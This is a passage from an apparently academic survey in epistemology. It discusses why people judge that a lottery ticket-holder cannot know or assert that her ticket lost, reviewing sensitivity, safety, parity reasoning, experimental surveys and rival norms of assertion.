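These judgements are in tension. The reader knows what her copy says, so if she also knows that the Bulls won, she can deduce that her copy has their score right and so isn't the misprinted one. DeRose finds it "intuitively repugnant" to claim to know the score while admitting that one's copy may, for all one knows, be the bad one. Sensitivity may explain why people make each judgement, but if closure holds and "know" means the same throughout, at least one of them must be wrong.

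Baumann (2020), in *DeRose on Lotteries*, objects that DeRose makes the comparison harder by switching from tickets to basketball. He would rather compare two people who both believe that a certain ticket has lost, one because of the odds and the other because of a newspaper report. This is a fairer test, and the sensitivity account passes it. Even in the newspaper lottery, someone who looks up the winning number has a sensitive belief that she has lost, because if she had won, her copy of the newspaper would almost certainly have shown it. The problem therefore comes from believing something about a ticket because of the odds, not from lotteries as a topic.

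The account also explains why people waver over whether the reader knows that her newspaper is accurate. If she is thinking about the misprinted copy, she will probably say she doesn't know. If she is thinking about why she takes this paper and not its careless rival, she may well say she does, and add that after years of following the scores she would have noticed frequent errors. DeRose points out that people waver in the same way about what she would believe if the paper weren't accurate. They may imagine her with the misprinted copy, suspecting nothing, or with a paper that makes constant mistakes, which she would have noticed.

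### Statistical thinking and methods bound to fail

Dudman thought that a claim stops being assertable as soon as the speaker relies on "mere" probability, and Stewart Cohen suggested that statistical reasons draw attention to the chance of error. DeRose replies with a conversation in which two people agree that newspapers make mistakes, that the reader's grounds are only probable, and that the chance of a mistake is too low to be worth considering. One of them then asks whether the Bulls won. The reader can still say "Yes, they won", perhaps adding "Says so right here". But leaving out probabilities doesn't help the ticket-holder. "It's a Super Lotto ticket, for heaven's sake, so it's a loser" contains no numbers, but it is no better as a ground for saying flatly that she has lost. So thinking about or mentioning probabilities doesn't seem to make the difference.

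Adler (2005), in *Reliabilist Justification (or Knowledge) as a Good Truth-Ratio*, focuses instead on the method. He imagines a factory in which exactly one widget in every 1,000 is defective. One inspector ignores his detector and stamps every widget "OK", so he is right 999 times in 1,000. His colleague tests every widget and is right 997 times in 1,000. Adler thinks that she can know, and flatly say, that a widget is OK, but that he can't. If he did say so, the manager would tell him that he means he is almost sure. According to Adler, the difference is that the man's method guarantees a mistake in every batch, whereas the woman could get every widget right.

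But a losing ticket can seem unknown even when a mistake isn't guaranteed. In the billionaire's lottery, someone who judged that each ticket had lost would probably be right about all million of them, and she still wouldn't seem to know. Adler also requires that the person not be lucky to be right, given her method and background knowledge. The no-winner cases don't refute that requirement, but it is hard to apply without first deciding what the ticket-holder knows.

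The example is also less like the newspaper case than it first appears. Nearly all of the careful inspector's mistakes are good widgets that she calls defective. Adler himself calculates how probable it is that a widget is good when the detector reads "OK", taking into account how rare defects are:

0.997 × 0.999 / (0.997 × 0.999 + 0.003 × 0.001) ≈ 0.999997

He attributes this reasoning to a third inspector, but the careful inspector also knows how rare defects are. "This widget is OK" is therefore more probable on her evidence than on her idle colleague's, which gives it a probability of 0.999. She makes more mistakes than her colleague overall, but not when she says that a widget is OK. The newspaper reader, by contrast, seems to know the score even though it is less probable than the ticket's losing.

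### Explanation, safety and normic support

Harman's explanation is that the reader can infer the score because it best explains her evidence. This is closely related to DeRose's explanation and usually gives the same results as sensitivity, since the connection between the game and the report would also have made the report different if the game had gone differently.

DeRose finds a case in which Harman's account and his own diverge. A woman who has read her copy of the newspaper watches her neighbour, a Knicks fan, pick up his. She says that he will be disappointed, because his copy reports that the Bulls won. She seems to know this, although the report in his copy doesn't explain the report in hers. Her belief is sensitive, because if his copy had reported a different result, the Bulls would probably have lost and her copy would have reported that too. A defender of Harman could reply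 that the game explains both reports, and that she may infer one effect of a common cause from another. DeRose accepts that repairs are possible, but thinks that they will bring Harman's account closer to his own.

Baumann wonders why *safety* couldn't explain the difference just as well. A belief is safe if the person could not easily have been wrong in holding it. Perhaps the ticket could easily have won, since a slightly different draw would have been enough, whereas something would have to go wrong at the newspaper for the score to be false. This sounds right for the original cases, but the newspaper lottery is a problem for it. If the reader could easily have held the one winning ticket in a million, she could as easily have picked up the one misprinted copy in a million and formed a false belief about the game in the same way. Pynn describes a rule Pelling proposed, which forbids an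 assertion if the speaker could easily have asserted something similar but false on similar grounds. This rule seems to forbid the reader to say that the Bulls won. A narrower kind of safety, which considers only the belief that the Bulls won, would let her say it, because that belief would be false only if the Bulls had lost and she had also picked up the bad copy.

The philosopher Martin Smith has proposed another condition, *normic support*. Evidence gives a belief normic support if, given that evidence, the belief's being false would need more explanation than its being true. If the paper has the wrong score, there must be some explanation, such as a tired typesetter. If the ticket has won, there is nothing special to explain, since one of the tickets had to win. Smith concludes that the odds don't even justify the belief that the ticket has lost. His condition separates the original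 cases correctly, but the newspaper lottery is again a difficulty. Once everyone knows about the printing procedure, a reader's having the misprinted copy needs no more explanation than a player's having the winning ticket. "The Bulls won" therefore seems to lack normic support, which is a problem for Smith's condition if DeRose is right that the reader could still assert it.

Sensitivity also has problems. Baumann starts with an ordinary lottery of a million tickets, then reverses the prizes so that all but one of the tickets win. Next, winning means staying alive and losing means being shot. The lottery then becomes Russian roulette with a million chambers and one bullet, and finally a medicine that kills one patient in a million. He finds it very plausible that someone who takes the medicine, and will in fact be fine, knows that she will survive. Since none of the changes from case to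 case seems relevant to knowledge, he concludes that the holder of a losing ticket in the original lottery can know that she has lost.

If Baumann is right about the patient, people sometimes apply the word "know" to insensitive beliefs, since she would expect to survive even if she were going to be the unlucky one. But the judgement isn't very stable. Hawthorne thinks people are reluctant to say they know they won't have a heart attack soon, and a patient might be just as reluctant if somebody asked her directly about this side effect. One could then argue through Baumann's series in reverse, from the ticket-holder's ignorance to the patient's.

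### Parity reasoning

Hawthorne explains the judgement about tickets by what he calls *parity reasoning*. Hill and Schechter illustrate it with a lottery of 1,000 tickets, in which ticket 1,000 will win. Suppose that someone knows, just from the odds, that ticket 1 will lose. She has the same evidence about tickets 2 to 999, which will also lose, so presumably she knows that each of them will lose. If she can combine this knowledge, she knows that the first 999 tickets will all lose, and she can deduce that ticket 1,000 will win. But nobody can find out which ticket will win a lottery this way, so it is tempting to conclude that she didn't know that ticket 1 would lose.

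In parity reasoning, a person thinks of a possibility as one of a set, sees that she has no better reason to rule it out than to rule out any of the others, and finds it absurd that she could rule them all out. This fits most of DeRose's cases. The newspaper reader doesn't normally think of the Bulls' losing as one of many equally likely possibilities. If she wonders whether hers is the misprinted copy, she does think in this way, and she no longer seems to know. Parity reasoning works even in the billionaire's lottery, where there is only a one in 100 chance that one of the million tickets has won. That chance may be enough to make it absurd to claim to know that every ticket has lost.

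Hill and Schechter find it plausible that people use parity reasoning, but they think it is fallacious because it assumes multi-premise closure, which they reject. In their example, the probability that ticket 1 will lose is 0.999, but the probability that the first 999 tickets will all lose is only 0.001. If they are right, parity reasoning might explain why the ticket-holder seems not to know that her ticket will lose, but it gives no reason to think that she doesn't know.

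In *Knowledge Attributions and Lottery Cases*, Turri (2016) doubts that Hawthorne's account explains even why people judge as they do. Hawthorne says that we can "see" people going through the process he describes, but it has at least four steps. Turri points out that nobody can simply observe something so complex in another person's mind, and that only experiments could show that it occurs. The same objection applies to DeRose's sensitivity account, which is also a claim about why people judge as they do.

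### Surveys about tickets and broadcasts

Philosophers have mostly relied on their own sense of what people would say, and they don't always agree. Baumann imagines two people who share a losing ticket, one of whom reads the result in the paper. He doubts she would tell the other "Now we know: we've lost!" and thinks she would more naturally say that it was no surprise.

Turri and Friedman (2013), in *Winners and losers in the folk epistemology of lotteries*, report the experiments that Nagel describes. In the first, 45 people in the United States read about Lois, who turns down a lottery ticket at a grocery store, saying that she isn't going to buy a losing ticket. The ticket is in fact a loser. Of the participants, 9 per cent said that Lois knew this, 80 per cent said that her belief was justified, and 96 per cent agreed that there was at least some chance that the ticket was a winner.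 So most of those who denied that she knew can't have done so on the ground that her belief was unjustified.

The second experiment comes closer to DeRose's contrast. Turri and Friedman divided 143 people among three stories about Ellen, who correctly concludes that her ticket has lost. In one story she misses the news and bases her conclusion on her one in ten million chance of winning. In another she sees a newscaster announce a different number, and she remembers that a newscaster has a one in ten million chance of misreporting it. In the third she sees the same announcement, but nobody mentions any odds.

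When Ellen relied on the odds of winning, 20 per cent of people said she knew her ticket had lost. When she relied on the broadcast with its stated chance of error, 66 per cent did, although almost the same proportions in the two cases, 88 and 90 per cent, agreed that her ticket might have won. When the broadcast story gave no odds, 80 per cent said she knew, and only 39 per cent agreed that there was a chance she had won. Among people who acknowledged the chance of error, 63 per cent still said she knew in each of the broadcast stories, compared with 14 per cent when she had only the odds. So people don't deny knowledge merely because they notice that someone could be wrong.

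The two stories give the same figure for the chance of error, but Ellen is less likely to have won in the one with the broadcast. In that story, she has won only if her number came up and the newscaster misreported it. If each has a chance of one in ten million, the chance of both is about one in 100 trillion. Perhaps people were responding to this difference.

Ebert, Smith and Durbach's results in *Lottery judgments* (2017) make this unlikely. They asked 168 people about Harry, who correctly believes that his ticket has lost, and varied the size of the lottery. One group began with a local raffle in which he had one chance in 10,000 of winning, and another with an imaginary "Universal Lottery" in which he had one chance in 10⁸⁰. Both groups also considered chances of one in 14 million and one in 100 million. The prize was always $100,000.

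In the raffle, 14 per cent said that Harry knew he had lost, not significantly different from the 17 per cent who said so in the Universal Lottery. The odds in the Universal Lottery are far more extreme than one in 100 trillion, so people don't seem to say "knows" after a broadcast because the probability of winning is low enough. Ebert and colleagues had expected size to matter, because their students seemed to change their minds when the odds became extreme. Size did affect judgements of justification, which rose from 82 per cent in the raffle to 97 per cent in the Universal Lottery. Across all the answers in this survey, including those about a rigged lottery, 19 per cent (94 of 494) ascribed knowledge and 90 per cent (442 of 493) ascribed justified belief. In the lotteries of 14 million and 100 million, when the belief was based on the odds alone, 16 to 17 per cent ascribed knowledge.

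Participants in a separate survey judged whether Harry would be justified in believing that his ticket had lost, and whether he would be justified in believing that it had very likely lost. Some philosophers had suggested that people call the first belief justified only because they confuse it with the second. When Harry knew only the odds, 94 per cent said that he would be justified in believing that his ticket had very likely lost, and 83 per cent that he would be justified in believing that it had lost. Asking about "very likely" first, which should have made the difference obvious, did not significantly change the answers about the unhedged belief. So most people seem to think that the odds justify believing that the ticket has lost, even when they have just considered the hedged belief. If they also think that a ticket-holder mustn't say "It lost", they must hold assertion to a higher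 standard than belief, or have some other objection to her saying it.

### Rigged lotteries and phone numbers

Harman's view might suggest that people ascribe knowledge when an explanation supports the statistics. Turri and Friedman tested this with a rigged lottery. Ellen learns from a special report that the mafia has fixed the lottery, leaving anyone outside the mafia with one chance in ten million. Only 14 per cent said that she knew she had lost, compared with 27 per cent when she relied on ordinary odds and 89 per cent when she saw the winning number on the news. The difference between 14 and 27 per cent was not significant.

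Other results are more favourable to Harman. In the survey by Ebert and colleagues, 24 per cent said that the ticket-holder knew when the mafia had rigged the lottery, significantly more than the 16 to 17 per cent for ordinary odds. They also report that a later study by Friedman and Turri found 35 per cent for a rigged lottery and 14 per cent for an ordinary one. An explanation of why the ticket lost may therefore make some difference, but in none of the three studies did most people say that the ticket-holder knew. DeRose's account fits this quite well, because if Ellen's ticket had somehow won, she would still have seen the report about the mafia and believed that she had lost.

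Turri and Friedman's last two experiments fit his account less well. Abigail's neighbour, a statistician, repays her with a ten-dollar bill and tells her its serial number is 99.999999 per cent certain not to be Barack Obama's mobile number. She answers flatly that it isn't Obama's number, and she is right. In another version, he tells her the number is equally certain to lose this week's lottery, and she answers flatly that it won't win. Of 242 people, 63 per cent of those who read the phone version said she knew, compared with 50 per cent of those who read the lottery version. When the statistician said only that the number was as likely to be Brad Pitt's as to win the lottery, the figures were 49 and 35 per cent respectively.

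Abigail's belief about Obama's number isn't sensitive. Even if the number had been his, she would have heard the same calculation and given the same answer. Yet nearly two-thirds of people said that she knew. Turri and Friedman think that people who deny knowledge about lotteries are partly repeating a familiar phrase, and note that "Hey, you never know" has been a lottery slogan. The phrase can't be the whole explanation, because the gap between phone numbers and lottery numbers was only 13 or 14 percentage points. It also doesn't explain why people were much more willing to say that Abigail knew about a lottery number on a bill than that Ellen knew about an ordinary ticket. Abigail makes a flat-out assertion in both versions, but Turri and Friedman didn't ask whether she should have made it.

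### Janice's ticket and Janice's beret

Turri did ask about assertion in a later experiment, designed to test whether people treat information about a whole group differently from information about one particular thing. An earlier study by the psychologist Gary Wells had suggested they do. Mock jurors had to decide whether the Blue Bus Company was liable for killing a dog. Some learned that the company owned 80 per cent of the buses in town. Others learned that an attendant had logged this particular bus as blue, and that such entries were right 80 per cent of the time. Both sets of jurors tended to put the probability at 80 per cent, but only those told about the log entry tended to find the company liable.

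In Turri's experiment, 209 people in the United States each read one of four stories about Janice. In two of them, somebody asks her whether her lottery ticket is a loser. In one, her research shows that 99 per cent of all lottery tickets lose; in the other, a statistical analysis of her numbers shows that they are 99 per cent likely to lose. In the remaining two stories, somebody asks whether her French beret contains "lidinium" fibres. In one, her research shows that 99 per cent of French berets contain them; in the other, a chemical analysis shows that hers is 99 per cent likely to. Turri didn't tell the participants whether the ticket had lost or whether the beret contained the fibres.

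The participants rated five statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), with 4 as neutral. They then estimated how likely it was that the ticket was a loser or that the beret contained the fibres. The average answers were as follows.

| Statement | Ticket, general odds (50 people) | Ticket, its own odds (53) | Beret, general odds (55) | Beret, its own odds (51) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
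| Janice thinks that it is so | 5.30 | 5.64 | 5.98 | 6.22 |
| It is true | 3.58 | 4.51 | 4.96 | 5.88 |
| She has good evidence | 5.52 | 5.81 | 6.15 | 6.27 |
| She should say that it is so | 3.84 | 5.06 | 5.58 | 6.00 |
| She knows that it is so | 3.24 | 4.62 | 4.75 | 5.55 |
| Estimated likelihood | 98.2% | 98.0% | 95.7% | 97.5% |

People tended to deny that Janice knew her ticket was a loser when she knew only the general odds about tickets, but they tended to say she did know when she had odds for her own ticket. The average for "should say" also rose, from 3.84 to 5.06, although people thought the ticket equally likely to lose in both stories.

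The average of 3.84 is weak evidence that it would be wrong for Janice to say that her ticket is a loser. It is close to the neutral midpoint, and 4 was both the median and the most common answer. Answers varied a good deal, with a standard deviation of 1.77, so with 50 people the average could easily have fallen anywhere from about 3.3 to 4.3.

The figure is harder to interpret because the question was whether Janice should say "It's a loser". A participant could think it acceptable for her to say this without agreeing that she should, perhaps because "It's almost certainly a loser" would be at least as good an answer. Turri also used a 99 per cent chance of losing, and someone might object to a flat assertion at those odds but not in a lottery of 20 million. Researchers testing the philosophers' judgement directly would have to ask whether Janice may say flatly that the ticket has lost,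 and use much longer odds.

We may learn more about how people treat lottery propositions from the truth ratings. Participants who read the general odds put the chance that Janice's ticket was a loser at 98 per cent on average, but rated "It's true that Janice's lottery ticket is a loser" at only 3.58. Agreeing with that statement comes close to flatly asserting that the ticket is a loser, and participants were reluctant to agree. Their reluctance looks much like what DeRose describes in the ticket-holder, although here too the chance of losing was only 99 per cent.

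Turri found that people's ratings of "knows" went closely with their ratings of "true" and "should say". These two ratings together accounted for 61 per cent of the variation in judgements of knowledge, and adding the other ratings, the estimated likelihood and the details of the story raised this only to 62 per cent. That is roughly what one would expect if people accepted the knowledge norm, that one should assert only what one knows. But it doesn't show which judgement depends on which, and the averages don't fit the norm perfectly. In all four stories people agreed more strongly that Janice should say it than that she knew it. Anyone who applied the norm strictly and denied that she knew it would also deny that she should say it. Some people may have denied the first and agreed with the second, but the averages don't show how many.

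The experiment also counts against sensitivity as a complete explanation. If Janice's ticket had been a winner, an analysis giving her numbers a 99 per cent chance of losing would presumably have come out the same, and she would still have believed it was a loser. Her belief that her beret contains the fibres is no more sensitive when it rests on research about French berets in general. Yet people tended to say that she knew in both cases. Parity reasoning doesn't easily explain the beret judgement either, since her beret is one of a large group, she has no special reason to think it isn't among the exceptions, and she can't know of every French beret that it contains the fibres.

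Turri's distinction between general and particular information explains why Janice's own odds helped, but not why people were more willing to ascribe knowledge about berets than about tickets when she had only general information about either. He doubts that any simple explanation will cover all the judgements people make about lotteries. Sensitivity could still be one influence on them, and it explains the contrast between the odds and a broadcast well. But the fact that people say the ticket-holder doesn't know isn't enough to show that they're right, since many of them say the opposite about slightly different stories with equally good odds.

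## Can the impropriety be explained without a knowledge norm?

Even if a ticket-holder doesn't know that her ticket lost, that may not be why she shouldn't say it did. Her remark might mislead people or tell them nothing useful, or it might break a rule that requires justified belief or certainty instead of knowledge. Any such explanation has to account for why "It lost" sounds wrong but "It almost certainly lost" sounds fine, and why a newspaper reader can say flatly that the Bulls won.

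### What "It lost" suggests about the speaker

Weiner (2005) argues in *Must we know what we say?* that a proper assertion must be true but needn't be known. He imagines a naval captain who has watched the French fleet manoeuvre all day and tells his lieutenant that the French will wait until night to attack. The captain doesn't know this, but Weiner thinks his assertion is proper if the French do wait. To rule out lucky guesses, Weiner adds that a speaker should have good reason to think what she says is true.

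A friend who says "Your ticket did not win" because of the odds meets both requirements, so Weiner needs another explanation of what is wrong with the remark. He draws on the philosopher H. P. Grice, who argued that people interpret one another on the assumption that everyone is trying to be cooperative, which includes giving as much information as the conversation requires. The ticket-holder already knows that she has almost certainly lost. If her friend were relying only on the odds, he would be telling her nothing new, so she assumes he has better evidence, such as a report of the draw. He could have foreseen this, so his remark is misleading even though it is true.

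Williamson agrees that the friend gives a false impression, but he explains it by the knowledge norm. Anyone who does something that requires authority, such as giving an order, represents himself as having that authority, and Williamson thinks the authority to assert something comes from knowing it. Weiner thinks the impression arises because the hearer tries to work out why her friend bothered to speak.

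To tell these explanations apart, we need a hearer who has no reason to wonder why the speaker bothered to say anything. Willard-Kyle, in *Being in a Position to Know is the Norm of Assertion*, suggests someone who is new to lotteries and has no idea what will happen to her ticket. "It lost" would tell her a great deal, so she can make sense of the remark without assuming that the speaker has inside information. Willard-Kyle thinks the assertion would still be improper. A defender of the truth norm could reply that the hearer would still assume the speaker had seen the result. But then hearers would expect speakers to have more to go on than the odds even when the odds alone would be news to them, and Grice's point about informativeness wouldn't explain why.

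A harder test is a conversation in which everyone knows that the speaker has only the odds. Suppose two colleagues share a ticket in a lottery of ten million. The draw took place an hour ago, and each knows that the other has been unable to look up the result. One of them says "It lost." He can't mislead her about his grounds, so on Weiner's account the only thing wrong with his remark is that it is pointless. But people don't usually respond to pointless remarks by complaining about the speaker's evidence. If he had told her that it was Tuesday, she might have said "I know." She is more likely to answer "It lost" with a complaint about his evidence, such as "You don't know that" or "You mean it probably lost." The knowledge norm predicts these complaints, although Williamson's charge of cheating no longer fits, since the speaker deceives nobody.

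Weiner allows speakers to flatly assert that a ticket lost when the remark has a point, for instance when the hearer needs reminding of the odds. In one example, a prankster has faked a broadcast in which the hearer's number comes up, and somebody who knows about the prank tells her, "Your ticket didn't win; that's a videotape of a fake broadcast." This sounds natural. But the speaker knows nothing about the real draw, and if the hearer asked whether her number had lost there too, he would have to say, "Well, almost certainly." The example may therefore show only that people speak loosely when they have something more urgent to correct.

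Another test is whether the speaker can cancel the misleading suggestion. "Some of the guests have left" suggests that some are still here, but the speaker can add "in fact, they all have" and nothing is wrong. If "It lost" were improper only because it suggests inside information, "It lost, though I'm only going by the odds" should be fine. It sounds little better, unless we hear the second half as turning the first into a hedged assertion. Willard-Kyle tries a similar sentence, in which the speaker says that the ticket lost because there are so many tickets, and finds it at least as bad as the plain "Your ticket lost". (His version has an extra fault, since it sounds as if the odds made the ticket lose.)

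### What the hearer needs to know

Hill and Schechter also use a principle in the spirit of Grice, though not one he stated. It says that a person who asserts *p* implies that she believes *p* is more relevant to her audience's informational needs than any other proposition she is justified in believing. The principle is stated in terms of belief and justification, not knowledge.

They apply it to Carol, who is wondering whether to tell Mary that her ticket will lose. Mary is deciding whether to keep the ticket or sell it for a penny. If there are ten million tickets and the prize is $5 million, the ticket has an expected value of

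$5,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 = $0.50,

which is fifty times what the buyer is offering. If Mary reasoned from "The ticket will lose", she would treat it as worthless and take the penny. What she needs to know is that it has a very small chance of winning. Carol can see this, so if she said "Your ticket will lose" she would misleadingly imply that nothing else she believes about the ticket matters more to Mary. She may have excellent reason to believe what she would be saying, and on Hill and Schechter's view she may even know it.

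The constraint forbids much less than the knowledge norm does. When nobody stands to gain or lose much, people can save time by treating a tiny probability as zero, because they will reach the same decision anyway. Hill and Schechter think that most situations are like this, and that a speaker in such a situation can properly say that a ticket will lose. They suggest that philosophers think otherwise because cases like Mary's are so memorable.

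This explains Carol's reluctance well, but it doesn't obviously explain Williamson's case. His ticket-holder isn't deciding anything, hardly cares about the result, and will hear it in a few minutes. If she idly asks whether her ticket won, "It lost" answers her question more directly than a remark about probabilities, so it seems to fit the constraint better. Yet those who share Williamson's judgement still think it would be wrong to say. Cancelling doesn't help much either. Carol could say "Your ticket will lose, but what matters to you is that it might win," which would correct any false impression about relevance, but Mary would think Carol had contradicted herself.

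### Rules about reasonable and justified belief

Some philosophers explain the fault by a rule of assertion that is weaker than the knowledge norm. One motive is that people rarely criticise a speaker who had good evidence but turned out to be wrong. Williamson says that such speakers break the rule but have an excuse, because they reasonably thought that they knew. Hill and Schechter reply that a practice with a demanding rule and a system of excuses is more complicated than one that simply requires justified belief, so we should prefer the simpler account if it explains as much. (They offer this rule only for comparison, and doubt that it is the whole truth about assertion.)

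Whether such a rule forbids "It lost" depends on whether the odds justify believing it, and philosophers who defend such rules disagree about that.

Lackey's rule is that one should assert something only if it is reasonable for one to believe it. She doesn't require the speaker to believe it, because of cases she calls selfless assertions. In one, a paediatrician knows the evidence that vaccines don't cause autism, but grief makes him stop believing that they don't when his daughter is diagnosed with autism soon after a vaccination. He realises that grief has distorted his judgement, so when a patient's parents ask, he tells them there is no connection. Lackey thinks he asserts this properly although he neither believes nor knows it.

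Lackey accepts that the odds make it reasonable to believe that a ticket has lost, so her rule permits the lottery assertion. To explain why it still sounds wrong, she adds that a speaker shouldn't assert something if it is reasonable for her to believe that doing so will mislead, given the purposes of the conversation. Willard-Kyle objects that this addition is too strict. He imagines a society in which men who hear a woman mention her education tend to assume that she went to secretarial school. A woman who studied philosophy surely doesn't have to correct this assumption every time she mentions her education, even if she can see people making it. He also asks why "It lost" should mislead anyone. Lackey could answer that hearers expect speakers to know what they assert, but she would then be admitting that knowledge matters to assertion. And since the colleagues with the shared ticket can't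 mislead each other about their grounds, it is hard to see how her addition could forbid "It lost" in their conversation.

Kvanvig's rule needs no addition to forbid the assertion. He requires the kind of justification that puts a person in a position to know, and the odds don't provide it. A speaker can have this kind of justification and still not know, if her belief is false or true only by luck. So someone who mistakes a film crew's foam for snow is allowed to say that there is snow outside. The ticket-holder's belief is true, but she lacks the right kind of justification. In surveys most people call her belief justified, but they may have a weaker kind of justification in mind.

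Descriptions of Igor Douven's view conflict. His rule is that one should assert only what is rationally credible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes him with Lackey, as someone whose rule permits lottery assertions and who has to explain away their oddness, whereas Willard-Kyle classes him with Kvanvig. A principle that Douven published in 2009 supports Willard-Kyle's description. It says that if a person rationally believes *p*, then

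Cr(she knows *p*) ≥ Cr(she doesn't know *p*),

where Cr is her degree of confidence. A ticket-holder who is 90 per cent confident that she doesn't know the result fails this condition, however sure she is that she has lost. So she can't rationally believe that she has lost, and the rule forbids her to say it.

Willard-Kyle doubts Douven's principle. He imagines a community where everyone is convinced that knowledge requires more than anybody can achieve. Its members still form beliefs by looking and listening, and it seems rational for them to believe that it is raining when they see rain, though they are nearly certain that they don't know it. He also objects that both Kvanvig and Douven define a good belief by its relation to knowledge. If a belief is good enough to assert only when it does well as an attempt to know, assertion seems to be fundamentally about knowledge. The two rules therefore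 can't explain the lottery case without some account of why the odds don't give knowledge, though this doesn't show that either rule is false.

A rule that requires only ordinary justified belief also has trouble with "It lost, but I don't know that it did". Hill and Schechter argue that the rule forbids nearly all sentences of this form. On the standard theory, a person fails to know something only if she doesn't believe it, it is false, she isn't justified in believing it, or she is right only by luck, like someone who reads the correct time from a stopped clock. If she justifiably believes that the train has left, she can hardly be justified in thinking that one of these is the case, so she can't justifiably add that she doesn't know. But the lottery looks like an exception. The ticket-holder can justifiably believe that she has lost, suspect no odd coincidence, and still have reason to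 think that the odds never give knowledge. The rule would then permit the absurd sentence. Hill and Schechter can avoid this by saying that she does know, which most people deny.

Willard-Kyle's own rule is that one should assert something only if one is in a position to know it. A person is in a position to know something if someone with her evidence and in her circumstances could know it, even if her psychology prevents her from believing it. Lackey's paediatrician is in a position to know that vaccines don't cause autism, and lacks only the belief. The ticket-holder isn't in a position to know that she has lost, because nobody could know it from the odds alone. No speaker is in a position to know "It lost, but I don't know that it did", because it is impossible for the speaker to know it. The rule therefore agrees with the knowledge norm about lotteries while requiring slightly less of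 speakers.

### Assertion as informing

In *Assertion, Sincerity, and Knowledge*, Hinchman (2013) puts less weight on the speaker's own knowledge than on what she can do for her listener. In his view, a speaker who tells someone something offers to settle the question for him, so her evidence has to be good enough for his needs. His example is Sheila, who has a nut allergy and has just split a muffin with Aaron, who merely dislikes the taste of nuts. Aaron asks whether the muffin contains any. Sheila thinks it very unlikely, but not unlikely enough for her to risk eating it, and the subway doors are closing, so she can't explain. Hinchman thinks she may tell Aaron that there are no nuts in it, although she hasn't settled the question for herself. If she kept quiet, he could fairly complain that she hadn't told him something when she easily could have.

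One might object that "Probably not" would have helped Aaron just as much and taken no longer. Hinchman would answer that this suggests the question is still open for someone with Aaron's needs, when Sheila thinks it isn't. The example is therefore not decisive, but it shows how he can deny that speakers must know what they assert and still connect assertion to knowledge, by requiring that the speaker be able to let her hearer know.

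In the lottery case, Susan tells Andrew that his ticket has lost, based only on the odds. She fails to inform him because her evidence can't give him knowledge. Hinchman compares her with Sally, who has overheard somebody at a television station apparently refer to the winner as "she". Sally's hearer, Aiden, is about to lose his house and must decide within the hour whether to load his furniture into a neighbour's van or wait for the result, hoping he has won. Hinchman thinks Sally may tell him flatly that he has lost. She could have misheard, but she has some evidence about how this draw came out, and that is enough for someone in Aiden's position. The odds alone would not have been enough even if Susan had been talking to someone in the same trouble, though it might have been kind to tell them they had lost.

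Hinchman infers that Susan's assertion is worse than a mistake. Nobody can know from the odds that the ticket has lost, whatever their needs, and Susan must be able to see this. He thinks that a person who couldn't inform anyone of something hasn't really settled it for herself, so Susan appears confused about what she is doing. This also explains why it sounds wrong for someone alone to exclaim "My ticket has lost!" because of the odds. Weiner and Hill and Schechter have difficulty explaining this case, since she has no audience to mislead and nobody's needs to neglect.

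Hinchman supports his view of Susan by pointing out that she would have to reason "It is very improbable that the ticket has won, so it has lost," which is obviously invalid. But "The paper says that the Bulls won, so they won" is also invalid, since papers make mistakes, and yet someone who concludes that they won isn't confused. He also needs the claim that newspapers can give people knowledge and lottery odds can't. His explanation depends on that contrast, as Williamson's does, and is harder to reconcile with the surveys, in which most people thought it justified to believe, without hedging, that a ticket had lost.

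### Certainty

If the ticket-holder doesn't know that she has lost, she presumably isn't certain of it either, so a norm requiring certainty, which is stronger than one requiring knowledge, would also forbid her to say it. *Certainty and Assertion* (Vollet 2020) develops Jason Stanley's 2008 proposal that one should assert only what is certain. The speaker's evidence must make the proposition certain, whether or not she feels sure of it. If feeling sure were enough, a man whose favourite guru had convinced him that he was a cabbage could properly assert it.

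This norm gives a simple explanation of why "It lost, but it's not certain that it did" sounds bad. If speakers should assert only what is certain, the first half presents the ticket's loss as certain and the second half denies that it is. To explain this, the knowledge norm needs Williamson's further claim that people dislike separating knowledge from certainty. Vollet, following Stanley, replies that people readily separate the two when they describe someone else, as in "She knows when the train leaves, but she's a cautious person and isn't certain of it." But this sentence is about how sure she feels. Vollet admits that people are reluctant to say that she knows it but, since she is cautious, it is not certain for her, and he explains that caution doesn't affect how good her evidence is. Even so, his norm is about evidence, so the sentences that sound fine don't directly support it.

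Many philosophers think that a certainty norm would forbid too many assertions. Duncan Pritchard describes Jenny, who gets off a train in an unfamiliar town, asks the first person she meets for directions, and sets off. He thinks that Jenny could pass the directions on, but that nobody would call her certain of them. Vollet answers that what counts as certain varies with the context. A passenger whose plane has just landed can look out of the window and say it is certain that she is on the ground. In a philosophy class about deceiving demons, a student may deny that it is certain there is a table in front of him, even though he can see it. By ordinary standards, Jenny may be certain enough to pass the directions on.

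However, the more Vollet relaxes the standard, the harder it becomes to rule out the ticket-holder's assertion that she has lost. He discusses a man whose wife asks whether he is certain that their car is in a particular part of the car park. The man can say that he is fairly certain, and Vollet thinks that in saying so he stands by his claim that the car is there. A ticket-holder can also say that she is fairly certain she has lost, and DeRose even lets her say "It's quite certain that it's a loser". Yet she still can't say "It's a loser". Vollet could reply that nothing is certain for a person unless she is in a position to know it, and that the odds don't put her in that position. This answers the objection, but it explains her lack of certainty by her lack of knowledge, so the certainty requirement adds nothing to the explanation in the lottery case.

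### No special rule for assertion

Greenberg argues in *There Is No (Sui Generis) Norm of Assertion* that assertion doesn't need a rule of its own, because a general rule against acting on epistemically faulty beliefs is enough. Someone who sincerely tells a tourist that the station is round the corner does so partly because she believes it is. If she had no good reason to believe it, we can criticise her for saying it as well as for believing it. He suggests that this is like criticising Theresa May's decision to call an early British election in 2017 on the grounds that she lacked evidence that she would increase her majority.

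Greenberg leaves open what makes a belief faulty. If people should act only on what they know, a friend who sincerely says "Your ticket did not win" because of the odds has acted on a faulty belief. If a justified or true belief is enough, the debate about lotteries can continue in those terms. Either way, he concludes, the case doesn't show that assertion has its own rule.

He thinks that earlier attempts to do without such a rule explained the wrong thing. Peter Pagin suggested that a person who asserts a lottery proposition misleads people by representing herself as knowing it, and that misleading people is morally wrong. Greenberg replies that what is wrong with the assertion is the speaker's evidence, not her morals. Bernard Williams held that one can object to an assertion only because the belief it expresses is false or because the speaker is insincere, but the first objection is to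 the belief and not to her saying it. Frank Hindriks and Kent Bach independently derived the knowledge norm from two other rules, that one should believe only what one knows and that one should assert only what one believes. Brian Ball objected that "should" is epistemic in the rule about belief and moral in the rule about assertion, so the conclusion doesn't follow. (Herman Cappelen is sceptical in a different way. He doubts that people's judgements about improper assertions are stable enough to call for a special rule.)

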